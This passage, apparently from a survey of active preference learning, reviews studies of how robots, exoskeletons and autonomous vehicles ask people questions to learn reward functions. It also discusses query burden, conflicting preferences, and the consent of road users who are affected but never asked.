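An unsuitable task can invalidate a test's results. Clarke spent a week on Acrobot, another standard control task, before finding that an agent could sometimes solve it with an untrained reward model, so none of the findings there about choosing labels were valid. Testing the agent with an untrained reward model first would reveal this problem early.

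Lin and colleagues' results suggest that labels chosen for one model may be less useful for its successor. An experiment that counts labels for only one model leaves out the cost of collecting new labels for the successor.

### Fairer comparisons

The most important control is a version of the same system that asks random questions, with the same candidates and labelling budget, as in Oh and colleagues' language-model tests. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced active sampling with random sampling in a system where people set limits on several competing goals, and kept the rest of the system fixed. Another experiment gave every competing method the same active sampling, to separate the effect of the questions from that of the feedback. The researchers also ran a case study on planning internal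 radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a user study, because their simulated users adjusted limits by fixed rules while real people explore and change course.

Researchers can also replay answers that people have already given. The system sees only the answers to the questions it chooses, so one dataset can support many repetitions. Zhao and Jun repeated their test 50 times on recorded human preferences, each time with a new split of the data. When they tested the reward models on choosing among eight responses, they used the same sets for every method, so none could gain an advantage from being given better responses by chance. Replay can't measure fatigue or the time a question takes, and the system can't ask questions outside the dataset.

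Tests on real answers have given mixed results. Actively chosen questions did better than random ones on Zhao and Jun's text preferences, but not on crowdworkers' answers in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks.

A study with new participants could include random questions in every session. The system would train a comparison model on some of the answers and hold back the rest to test both that model and the one trained on actively chosen questions. If the models are right about 80% of the time, 20 test questions per person give a model's accuracy for each person a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to learn much about that individual. Over 30 people, the standard error of the average accuracy falls to about 1.6 points if all the answers are independent, which is small enough to detect a difference that would matter in practice.

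## Robots that work alongside people

Active questioning suits robots that share a home or workplace with people, because the person who answers usually also lives with the result. But asking works well only if the robot can identify whose preferences count and interacts with that person often enough for the answers to be worth collecting. They must also share a task, so that the person understands the options. The person needs time to stop and answer, and the robot needs a safe way to show the alternatives.

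| Condition | Factory vehicle or arm | Home robot | Assistive arm | Wearable robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable user | A supervisor, but many others share the floor | A household, plus visitors | Yes, though a carer may have a say | Yes, the wearer |
| Repeated contact | Yes, with changing shifts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared task | Yes, and it seldom changes | Many small tasks | Yes | Yes |
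| Time to pause | Between jobs, at a cost | Usually | Usually, but not with a spoon near someone's mouth | Only between trials |
| Safe alternatives | On a map or in simulation | In simulation | In simulation or on video | The wearer has to feel them |

None of the four fully meets every condition. A wearable robot has the most clearly defined user, but its questions take the longest to answer. A factory supervisor can compare two routes on a screen in seconds, but the user is less clearly defined because the routes also affect people who never see the screen.

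### A demonstration first, then questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, had 15 people teach a Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. The participants steered the arm from a keyboard. One system learned a reward function from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers then trained a policy on each reward function in simulation and ran it on the real arm, in a different scene from the one used for teaching.

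Participants thought the robot that asked questions did the task better, and they would rather use that system again (both $p < 0.05$). Many had struggled to control the arm, so their demonstrations were poor. The system that relied on demonstrations alone often gave too much weight to avoiding the block. In a test scene where the block stood closer to the robot, the arm sometimes didn't try to reach the goal.

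In tests against known reward functions, one demonstration and 10 questions made the system as accurate as 20 questions alone did on the Fetch task, 30 on a driving task and 35 on a spacecraft landing. But on the Fetch task, starting with three demonstrations was worse than starting with one, because good demonstrations of that task are hard to give and bad ones make the system confident in the wrong reward function.

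The user study shows that questions are a useful addition to demonstrations. No participants answered random questions, so the study can't show whether it matters which questions the robot asks. The robot also chose its questions by volume removal, a method in which the group's work on easy questions had found shortcomings. One participant found it tricky to work out what a question was about.

### Asking about what the person taught badly

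People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep the mug upright and away from the laptop but overlook how close the mug comes to the person at the table. The robot may then infer that this distance doesn't matter.

In the corridor example, careless demonstrations might leave the robot 90% sure that the person is indifferent to how it passes and only 10% sure that they are careful, when they are in fact careful. The wide-or-close question is then expected to yield only 0.04 bits of information, so the robot will probably ask about something else. If it does ask, it needs four consecutive answers of "wide" before "careful" becomes the more probable explanation. If the robot had ignored the demonstrations on this point and started from even odds, the question would have been expected to yield 0.13 bits, and one answer of "wide"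 would have been enough.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the belief in this way before the first question. Their system sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those they taught badly and those that are irrelevant. Statistical patterns in the demonstrations indicate which were taught badly, and a language model votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant. The system then starts from a Gaussian belief over the weights $w$,

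$$b(w) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - \mu)^\top \Lambda\, (w - \mu)\right)$$

where $\mu$ holds the expected weights and $\Lambda$ the precision, which is high where the system is confident. Well-taught features keep the mean and precision that the demonstrations gave them. For badly taught features, the precision is zero, so the demonstrations no longer count. Irrelevant features get a mean of zero and a precision that increases with the share of votes against them. The system needs no special rule for choosing questions after that. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the badly taught features, so ordinary information gain picks questions about them.

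The robot can also explain each question, for example by saying that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and asking the person to focus on that. It then assumes the answer reflects only that feature and leaves the others out of the Bradley–Terry formula.

#### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and another carrying coffee near a laptop. A program gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and then answered the questions. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief led to 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The 13% average is a better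 guide to what a user could expect, since the 30.8% gap is the best of many results.

Explanations had mixed effects in these simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the reward peaked after a few explained questions and then fell. The answers had taught the robot about the neglected feature, but nothing about how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature, but they have not tested this.

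#### Results with people

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene, with and without the corrected belief and with and without explanations. Each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks under all four conditions, 80 in total. The corrected belief and the explanations each led to a significantly better reward function, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale, while the corrected belief did not change it. But participants did not clearly prefer explanations when they ranked the four conditions. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves.

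The study left out the hardest part of the method, which is identifying the feature that the demonstrations neglected. The researchers told the system which feature it was, and a program gave the demonstrations so that everyone started from the same belief. On a real job, the system would have to identify the feature without help. In simulation, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature that the demonstrations had taught well. The participants also answered according to four assigned goals, so the study doesn't show whether the method can learn what people want for themselves.

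Finally, the researchers tried the method on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. All the learning took place in simulation, and the arm carried out only the final paths. When the demonstrations did not account for the cat, the knife passed much closer to it after ten questions with standard active learning than with the new method. When they did not account for the direction of the blade, the new method, standard active learning and random questions all produced similar paths.

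### Showing bad options safely

Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated clips because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm next to a person would be dangerous. A safety filter could block the dangerous trajectories, but then people would compare only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model trained on those comparisons tends to overrate the behaviour they would have rejected. In simulation, participants can safely judge dangerous behaviour too, such as a knife passing very close to someone.

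Comparing clips is also physically easier than guiding the arm. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparing clips and 31.7 for the corrections. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

A video clip can show how close a robot comes to a person, but not how hard it grips or how an exoskeleton pushes on a leg. For tasks that involve contact, the person has to try the options, so the designer has to offer only safe ones.

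### Asking in the middle of the job

The robots described so far learned before they started work. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the robot asks during the task, when it reaches a decision that depends on what the person wants. It first trains in simulation on many possible reward functions. For each one, this gives it an estimate of the total future reward from taking any action in any state. On the job, it uses these estimates to score questions about two actions by the expected value of information, here the expected improvement in its next action. The robot asks the highest-scoring question if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise carries on working. Because the training has already supplied the estimates, the robot doesn't have to train a new policy for every possible answer. (The formula printed in the paper picks the best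 action separately for each reward function. With exact Bayesian updates, that version would always equal zero, so this description follows the paper's explanation in words.)

Myers and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slower one, with no room to move left. An impatient person would want to overtake on the right and a patient one would want to slow down, so asking which they prefer determines what the car should do. On an empty road, both might want the car to carry on, so asking would be a pointless interruption.

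In an online driving simulation, 22 people tried this method and two alternatives for five drives each. One alternative asked at random moments, and the other asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Immediate repeats of the same question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
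| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at the important points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The uncertainty method mostly repeated its questions. Presumably the answers often left it just as uncertain about the value of its best action, so it asked again at the next step. Value of information avoids this by giving no value to a question whose answer can't change the next action. The improvement in speed was clear, but the differences in lane keeping were small compared with their standard errors. The random method also differed mainly in when it asked, since it always asked about the two actions it rated highest. The study therefore supports choosing when to ask more strongly than choosing what to ask.

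The method assumes that the person answers immediately. This is a problem for a moving car, which can't pause for an answer the way a simulation can. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting several steps ahead so that the question comes early enough. The assumption is more realistic for a slow indoor robot, which can usually stand still for a few seconds. They tested the method on such a robot, a Fetch arm that pushed a cup to a chosen spot, but a program answered the questions instead of a person. The threshold for asking should also depend on what the person is doing, because the same question is more of a nuisance during a phone call than during a coffee break.

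### Two minutes per question

Even an efficient method can take too much of a person's time when the robot is wearable. Park and Collins assume that each question takes two minutes. At that rate, the 413 questions their method needed with simulated wearers would take almost 14 hours. The roughly 50 questions that were enough for their easier test would take under two hours, which is much more realistic.

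The system also has to learn how each setting affects the wearer's body, because the same exoskeleton can affect two people quite differently, for example in how much effort each step takes. Park and Collins therefore use one model to predict what a setting does to the wearer and another to predict how much the wearer likes the result. Choosing questions by information gain takes only the second model into account, and it made the first less accurate. With Park and Collins's method, the first model predicted the effects on the body as well as it did with random questions, but needed fewer than half as many.

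#### When the person changes

People's bodies adapt to an exoskeleton, so early measurements go out of date. Park and Collins simulated wearers whose adaptation was 95% complete after 200 questions, or 400 minutes of use. Their system gave recent measurements more weight and learned from the data how quickly to discount old ones. By the end, it predicted the effects of a setting better than a version that weighted all measurements equally, and almost as well as one that was given the true rate of adaptation.

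In those simulations, the wearer's body changed but their preferences did not. In practice, people's preferences may also change as they get used to a robot. A new user may want the robot to announce every movement but find this tiresome a month later. A robot could check for such changes by occasionally repeating an old question. A careful person in the corridor answers "close" by mistake 12% of the time, so one reversed answer is weak evidence that their preferences have changed. Two in a row would happen by chance only 1.4% of the time if the mistakes are independent, so they would be a good reason to start asking again.

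### The burden of answering

Questions that are easy for a student at a screen can be exhausting for the people an assistive robot is meant to help. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. The robot needed to know how fast to move, how far away to stay and how often to announce what it was doing. Each participant expressed their preferences by three methods:

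- A questionnaire about each setting in seven situations took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- Free comments, which a language model turned into rules for the robot, took 6 minutes 16 seconds.
- Comparisons between pairs of settings would have required up to 153 answers. The researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41.

The comparisons also scored worst on every measure of workload. This is not a fair test of active learning, because participants had to work through every pair rather than only informative ones chosen by a system. But each comparison took about 44 seconds, so even 15 well-chosen ones would take 11 minutes, longer than either alternative. When a robot needs only a few settings that people can easily name, it should probably ask for them directly. Comparisons are more useful for preferences that are hard to put into words, such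 as how an arm should move when it hands over a cup.

The participants and three occupational therapists rated the rules from the free comments highly. But the study did not test whether those rules led to better behaviour than the questionnaire would have. It also included only people who could speak or type.

Studies with people generally keep the number of questions low. *CRED* (2026) asked participants for only six comparisons per task and, to avoid tiring them, limited how many methods they tried. The learned reward functions then ran on physical robots. Merker and colleagues asked ten questions per task, and Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 in the Fetch study. These numbers are realistic for a reward with a few known features, but far too low to train the neural networks that learned from hundreds or thousands of labels.

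Waiting for questions can be as tiresome as answering them. In the Fetch study, the system needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, or 11 minutes for all 15. Several participants complained about this, which may be why participants didn't rate the system as easier to use than giving five demonstrations. Preparing a list of questions in advance or generating them in batches shortens the wait. A system could also prepare the next question while the person watches the clips. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the system can prepare a follow-up question for each, though this doubles the computing.

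The least disruptive option is for the robot to learn without asking. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier robot that watched people do their part of a shared task, such as making a pizza, and combined these observations with occasional button presses. Observation takes none of the person's time, but it mainly shows how they do their own part, and they may want the robot to work differently.

### Showing what the robot has learned

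A person who teaches a robot also wants to know whether it is learning, and the questions are often their only evidence. Questions chosen for information gain can be misleading. They tend to compare options that the robot currently rates about equally, because it can't predict which one the person will prefer. These options may stay mediocre as the robot learns, even though it can already do better. After seeing one unimpressive pair after another, the person may well conclude that their answers are being ignored.

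*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) used simulations and in-person studies to compare ways of choosing a robot's questions. Questions chosen only to inform the robot told people no more about what it had learned than random questions did, and questions chosen only to reveal the robot's progress taught it no more than random ones. A method that combined both aims achieved both, moving towards revealing questions later in the session, when the robot has less left to learn and more to show.

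*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tackles the same problem by improving the options over time. The method keeps a distribution of candidate behaviours and shifts it towards the ones that the person ranks highly. To build a question, it draws many candidates from the distribution, sorts them into three clusters and shows the most central behaviour of each, which keeps the options different enough to tell apart.

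Fourteen people tried this method, information gain, and a version of the method without the clusters. They taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot to express emotions through gestures. They rated how well the robot adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8, giving this method 5.2 and information gain 4.5. They also found this method's questions easier than those from the version without clusters, and ranked this method first overall. In simulation, the preferences learned with information gain were slightly more accurate on all four tasks. People therefore preferred a robot that visibly improved to one that was probably learning a little more from each answer. The small loss in accuracy may be worthwhile if it keeps people answering.

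### The user and everyone else

All these methods learn what one person wants, but a robot in a shared space affects others too. Nils Wilde's doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020), includes a study that shows how their interests can be overlooked. In the study, 31 people drew an average of 21 traffic rules each for a transport robot, such as roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, on a map of a simulated industrial site. The system then asked them up to 20 times to compare the best route so far with an alternative that might be quicker but break some of their rules.

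Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative. At first, the robot's jobs took 81% longer than they would have without any rules. After the questions, they took 55% longer, so journey times fell by about 14%. By Wilde's measure, the robot's movements also became less predictable.

This is a good result for the person running the site, but pedestrians shared the site, and some of the rules were there for their benefit. A supervisor who lets the robot speed through a walkway saves time but makes things worse for the people walking there. The interface showed how long each route would take and which rules it broke, but not how the route would feel to pedestrians. Wilde's pedestrians were imaginary, but on a real site an employer could easily have the robot's co-workers answer questions too, before it arrives.

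#### Asking the people it passes

In *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022), a robot must move through a crowd without bothering anyone. Ten students and professionals in robotics compared 1,500 pairs of simulated clips, and the researchers added 500 demonstrations of their own. The researchers trained a single reward model on everyone's answers. The simulated pedestrians did not react to the robot, so it could not learn to force people to move out of its way.

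In simulated crowds of 15, the robot spent 4.8% of its time uncomfortably close to someone, compared with 25.1% for SARL, an earlier method with a hand-written reward. The robot also arrived sooner, after 34 seconds on average instead of 39.

The researchers then had ten people walk through an open space with a real robot and rate its behaviour. Those who came within 0.6 metres of it for more than two seconds found the new method more comfortable than SARL. Those who kept their distance rated the two methods about equally comfortable, probably because they had little to judge. The participants were mostly men, with an average age of 22, so their ratings are little evidence of how a child or someone with a walking frame would feel. The researchers also did not compare chosen questions with random ones.

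#### When people disagree

Pooling the answers works if people want roughly the same thing. If they don't, the robot should first try to recognise who is there and keep a separate belief about what each person wants. That is enough when people use the robot at different times, but when they are together, it also needs a way to combine their wishes. For example, the corridor robot could slow down and keep to a middle path, if both careful and hurried people find that acceptable.

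| Way of passing | Careful person | Hurried person | Total, one of each | Total, one careful and three hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Close | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Slow, middle path | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

With one person of each kind, the middle path is clearly best, but the robot would not learn this by asking only about wide and close. Questions that best separate two people's preferences don't necessarily reveal a compromise. With three hurried people and one careful person, passing close gives the highest total but leaves the careful person badly off. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would still choose the middle path. More questions about how the robot should pass can't settle which rule is fairer, so the household or employer has to decide.

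Adding up rewards also assumes that everyone's rewards are on the same scale. Comparisons don't establish this, since someone who answers carelessly looks the same as someone who doesn't care much. If the robot treats everyone as equally reliable, careless answerers will get less say. The robot could rescale each person's rewards to the same range, but then a mild preference would count as much as a strong one. None of the studies in this section had people with conflicting wishes train the same robot, so it is unclear how well any of these remedies would work.

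Visitors and passers-by need a different solution because the robot has no estimate of their preferences. One sensible approach is to start with cautious limits on speed and distance, based on the answers of a wide range of people. The user's answers could then change how the robot behaves towards the user, but not loosen the limits that protect others. The owner of a building can at least ask visitors afterwards how the robot made them feel, which is rarely possible with the people a car passes on the road.

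## Why road users are hard to ask

Suppose an autonomous vehicle has to join a busy motorway in front of a stranger's car. It could wait for a wide gap, or move in now and leave the stranger only ten metres. The stranger probably prefers one of these, and the vehicle's planning system would benefit from that information. A household robot could stop and ask its owner, but on the motorway no step of the query loop works.

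### One merge, step by step

The system has no good way to ask road users a question. Block, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Road Ahead* that a vehicle can express little through movement beyond turning its wheels and perhaps its mirrors. Engineers have added light strips, screens and sounds, but mostly to show what the vehicle is about to do, and it is unclear how well these work or whether they distract people. Road users can't easily reply either, because a signal such as a flash of the headlights may mean "go ahead" or "get out of my way".

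There is also too little time to ask. At 100 km/h, both cars travel 28 metres every second. Even if the stranger could watch two five-second clips in a row, they would travel 280 metres with their eyes off the road, and the merge would be over before they could answer.

Even if the stranger did answer, the vehicle would probably never meet them again, so the answer could only help it deal with other people. With only one answer per person, an even mix of careful and hurried people looks the same as a population of indifferent ones, as in the corridor example. Asking each person a second, similar question would tell the two populations apart. With the corridor's reward differences, careful and hurried people would give the same answer twice 79% of the time, and indifferent people only 50%. But to match each person's two answers, the system would have to recognise people, for instance by their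 number plates. *Advancing the State of AV-Vulnerable Road User Interaction* (Joshi, Block and colleagues, 2023) already counts the potentially identifiable data that vehicles collect about their surroundings as an ethical problem.

Finally, the vehicle can merge only once, so it can't show the stranger both options, and one of them may be dangerous. In the corridor, the most informative question contrasted passing very wide with passing very close. On the motorway, passing very close is a near miss. At 100 km/h, a vehicle covers ten metres in about a third of a second, which is less time than most drivers need to react.

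### Consent and exposure to risk

Unlike participants in a laboratory study, who normally learn what it involves and agree to it first, a road user behind a driverless car has not agreed to anything and may not know that the car has no driver.

Every driver, including a learner, imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it, and the law allows this because everyone benefits from the roads. A vehicle that drives as well as it can and learns from whatever happens can reasonably be defended on the same grounds. The defence is much weaker if the vehicle takes the closer gap to see how a stranger reacts, because the stranger then bears an extra risk so that the operator can learn something.

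The extra risk could be tiny for each person and still matter across a fleet. If a deliberately close merge added a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, 62,000 such merges would carry a 46% chance of at least one extra collision. Zephyr-7B's preference training used that many labelled pairs.

In practice, regulators decide on the public's behalf, and they can change their minds. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after a string of incidents. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that one of the cars had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Such oversight protects people after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't give individual road users a say.

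Unlike other road users, test drivers agree to take part, but they still face risk. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles, and that some needed months off work.

### Preferences that depend on the encounter

Even with better communication, a road user may have no settled preference to report. If they have already slowed down to make room for the vehicle, they may now find it more annoying if it waits for a wider gap than if it merges. If the vehicle signals late, they may object to a merge they would otherwise have welcomed.

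*Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) describes a similar change in a passenger who first wants the car to let another driver merge, but becomes frustrated with that driver's behaviour and then wants to speed up and overtake. Basu designed linked pairs of comparisons to detect such changes. But in the user study, the two reward functions learned for each person did not differ significantly, so there is little evidence of how often this happens.

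This dependence also makes the encounter hard to show. A clip of the merge has to include some reaction from the stranger's car. If that car brakes gently but the viewer would have accelerated, the viewer is judging an encounter that would have gone differently if they had been driving.

The passenger's interests may conflict with the stranger's too. A simple way to account for both is

$$R = R_{\text{passenger}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{stranger}}$$

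where $\lambda$ sets how much the stranger counts. Questions to passengers can reveal $R_{\text{passenger}}$, but however many of them the system asks, it will learn nothing directly about $R_{\text{stranger}}$. They can't settle $\lambda$ either, since a passenger who says that strangers should count for little is hardly a neutral judge. Real encounters can also involve cyclists, other vehicles and remote operators, each with their own interests.

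Expectations also vary from place to place. Block and colleagues contrast cultures where people expect an autonomous vehicle to be cautious and give way to pedestrians with others where they expect it to keep traffic moving. Within one city, a wheelchair user, a blind pedestrian and a fire crew may need different things from the same car. Answers from one group or town may therefore be a poor guide to what another wants.

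### Asking the people in the car

Passengers are the easiest people to ask because they have time, an app and a reason to reply. But they may not know what they want, as Basu found when testing the common assumption that people want a self-driving car to drive as they do.

Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. Basu disguised each student's own driving by changing the scenery and smoothing out jerky steering, and did not tell the students that it was among the four. To compare the styles, Basu scored how defensive each was, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front.

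Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own ($p = 0.012$). On each task, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The gap between preferred and actual style also depended on the task ($p = 0.010$), so a single defensiveness setting would not have suited people on every task.

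These $p$-values overstate the evidence, because each participant contributed several data points and the tests appear to have treated them as independent. Most participants were also under 25. Still, the result is a reason not to learn a passenger's preferences from how they drive. It is also mildly good news for the stranger, since larger gaps counted as more defensive, but a passenger's preferences protect other people only when they happen to match those people's interests.

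A passenger's rating won't always match the experience of other road users, because a passenger can give a perfect score to a trip that annoyed every driver behind the car. Efrati's *Waymo's Backseat Drivers* described internal data from an early period of Waymo's service, including rider feedback from more than 10,500 trips. According to The Information, which published the data, 70% of riders in the Phoenix area gave their trips a perfect score. Some passengers complained that the car had made them late for work.

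Other methods learn from whoever is in control. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses a language model to turn a driver's correction and explanation into changes to the reward weights. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show a supervisor the path a simulated car is about to take. If the supervisor steps in, the system records that they prefer their own action to the car's, at that moment and at several predicted later ones. In both methods, the person decides when to give feedback, so the system doesn't choose the questions. Neither method gets feedback from anyone outside the car.

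#### TrajHF and aggressive driving

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) teach a planner one driving style without asking the people around the car. Several of the researchers work for the carmaker Li Auto. Their method, TrajHF, starts with moments when human drivers took over from the car. They sorted these into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find scenes where driving style matters. The resulting dataset contains 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving.

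For each scene, the planner generates eight trajectories. The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ depends on how close it is to the human's trajectory $\tau_h$:

$$R(\tau) = -\tfrac12\, d_{\text{avg}}(\tau, \tau_h) - \tfrac12\, d_{\text{final}}(\tau, \tau_h)$$

Here $d_{\text{avg}}$ is the average distance between the two and $d_{\text{final}}$ is the distance between their end points. Training makes trajectories with above-average rewards more likely, while a separate term keeps the planner close to its original behaviour. Humans give feedback by deciding which recordings count as aggressive, not by comparing trajectories during training.

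People did compare trajectories in the evaluation, where five professional annotators saw the tuned planner's output next to the original's for 199 clips, without knowing which was which. On average, they judged that the tuned planner matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original in 75% of clips, compared with 65% for a planner tuned by ordinary imitation. Ties counted as successes, so a planner identical to the original would have scored 100%. The researchers also hand-picked the clips from cases where the original planner was far from the desired style.

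In one published example, the original planner stays behind some vulnerable road users (a term that includes pedestrians and cyclists), while the tuned planner moves into the oncoming lane to pass them. This is a success for a method that aims at aggressive driving, but the people being passed might well object. The reported results for Li Auto's clips cover style and distance from recorded driving, but not collisions.

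### Asking people who watch recordings

Unlike the stranger, annotators can take their time, see several alternatives and judge dangerous ones from a desk. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used annotators to rate driving in rare situations for a public dataset from Waymo. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with scenes such as cyclists losing control and drivers cutting in.

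The researchers collected the ratings in several steps:

1. Rules and a language model searched the driving logs for rare situations. In a test on 6.4 million miles of driving, this search kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those.
2. Annotators marked the moment in each segment when the vehicle had to make an important decision.
3. A model generated up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. The system grouped them by features such as speed and lane changes, and picked a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
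4. Trained raters chose three of these, including at least one good one, and scored them from 0 to 10.

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. If raters applied these rules literally, a trajectory with a single safety fault would still score 8, although Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe trajectory. A merge that is legal and avoids a near miss but makes the stranger uncomfortable might lose no points.

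Waymo released these ratings for 479 segments. To score a new planner, researchers find the rated trajectory that gives the highest result under

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(0,\, e-1)}$$

where $s$ is the raters' score and $e$ is the distance from the rated trajectory as a multiple of the allowed distance. They do this at three and five seconds and average the results, with a minimum of 4. After five seconds at ordinary road speeds, the allowed distance is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. That tolerance makes sense for comparing general manoeuvres. For the merge, though, seven metres could turn a comfortable gap into a frightening one without changing the score.

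The ratings capture something that imitation misses. Across 19 submitted planners, closeness to recorded driving was only mildly related to the rating-based score. One team used the score as a reward for reinforcement learning, and its planner, Poutine, scored highest of those Xu and colleagues describe in detail.

A more basic limitation is that raters judged each trajectory against what other road users had done in the recording. If the vehicle merges earlier, the other car still moves as it did in the recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the company considers such replays insufficient for testing and uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts. The same objection applies to ratings of how a manoeuvre affects other people.

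*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes asking annotators directly about other people's interests by having them choose the more ethically appropriate of two simulated drives. A Bradley–Terry model would then learn a reward function from their choices. This question is closer to what matters to other road users, but a single reward function would treat moral disagreement between annotators as noise, and the annotators would still be guessing how a merge felt to the other driver.

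#### When software gives the judgement

Some recent systems do not use human annotators. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a planner proposes trajectories, and an automatic evaluator's scores determine which ones count as "preferred" for training.

Waymo does something similar at a much larger scale. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system called the Critic that searches the fleet's driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them and checks the results in simulation. By August 2026, the Critic was examining millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Waymo had tuned it to evaluate safety, legality and how comfortable the braking feels. Human engineers concentrate on the hardest cases.

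Neither of these accounts mentions asking other road users what they thought. In a letter to a California regulator, Waymo says it listens to riders, community leaders and other stakeholders. These conversations may influence policy, but they are very different from asking someone to compare two merges.

### Asking people to play the pedestrian

Simulators let people answer from the road user's position without being in danger. In an experiment published in 2024, 124 students at the University of Warwick controlled a pedestrian who had to cross a road in a simple two-dimensional game. The students had given informed consent, unlike strangers on a motorway.

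After each crossing, they rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to +3. The researchers had trained 125 cars in advance, one for each combination of three reward terms with five settings each. The next crossing used the car whose settings matched the latest ratings, so the car seemed to adapt at once. Each person completed five blocks of ten crossings, and every block began with the same standard car.

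During the first block, the median rating rose significantly, from −1.33 to −0.66 ($p = 0.005$), but remained on the unsafe side of the scale. Ratings did not rise significantly within the last three blocks. Cars driven by a person got a median rating of 1.67. The trained cars often moved erratically, partly because the researchers had not trained them fully. No group of participants encountered randomly chosen cars, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using participants' ratings.

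The design also had no term for how much room the car gave the pedestrian, which pedestrians probably care about. The three adjustable terms rewarded speed, progress towards the car's destination and steady steering, and a separate penalty prevented collisions. Someone who found the car too close could give it a bad rating, but the system had no setting that would directly make it keep its distance.

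More realistic simulators could help, since a person needs a sense of scale and speed to judge a close pass. Block and colleagues say that combining real-world data with simulation and virtual reality has had limited success because the variety of real streets is hard to represent. Learned simulators can also generate faulty images. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), the person labelling the agent's behaviour could skip a question if such errors made it unclear. Even in a perfect simulation, people may be bolder than they would be at a real crossing, because nobody gets hurt.

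### How the questions were chosen

None of these four studies chose its questions by how much the answers were likely to teach.

| Study | Who answered | What decided the options |
|---|---|---|
| Basu | Passengers in a simulator | The same four types of style for everyone, in random order |
| Li and colleagues | Professional annotators | Clips picked by hand, with the output of two planners |
| Xu and colleagues | Trained raters | Rules for finding rare scenes, then varied trajectories |
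| Warwick experiment | Students controlling a pedestrian | The participant's latest ratings |

Driving researchers have used active selection, but Sadigh and colleagues in 2017, and Basu in later experiments, used it to ask people how they would like their own car to drive.

Rules can still do much of what an acquisition function would. The scenes in Waymo's dataset come from about 0.03% of driving, so if the researchers had picked 479 stretches of driving at random, they would probably have found none of them. Clarke's experiments suggested that choosing questions helps most when informative behaviour is uncommon but present among the candidates, and the search rules ensure it is present. An acquisition function could then decide which of the rare scenes most need a human answer, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

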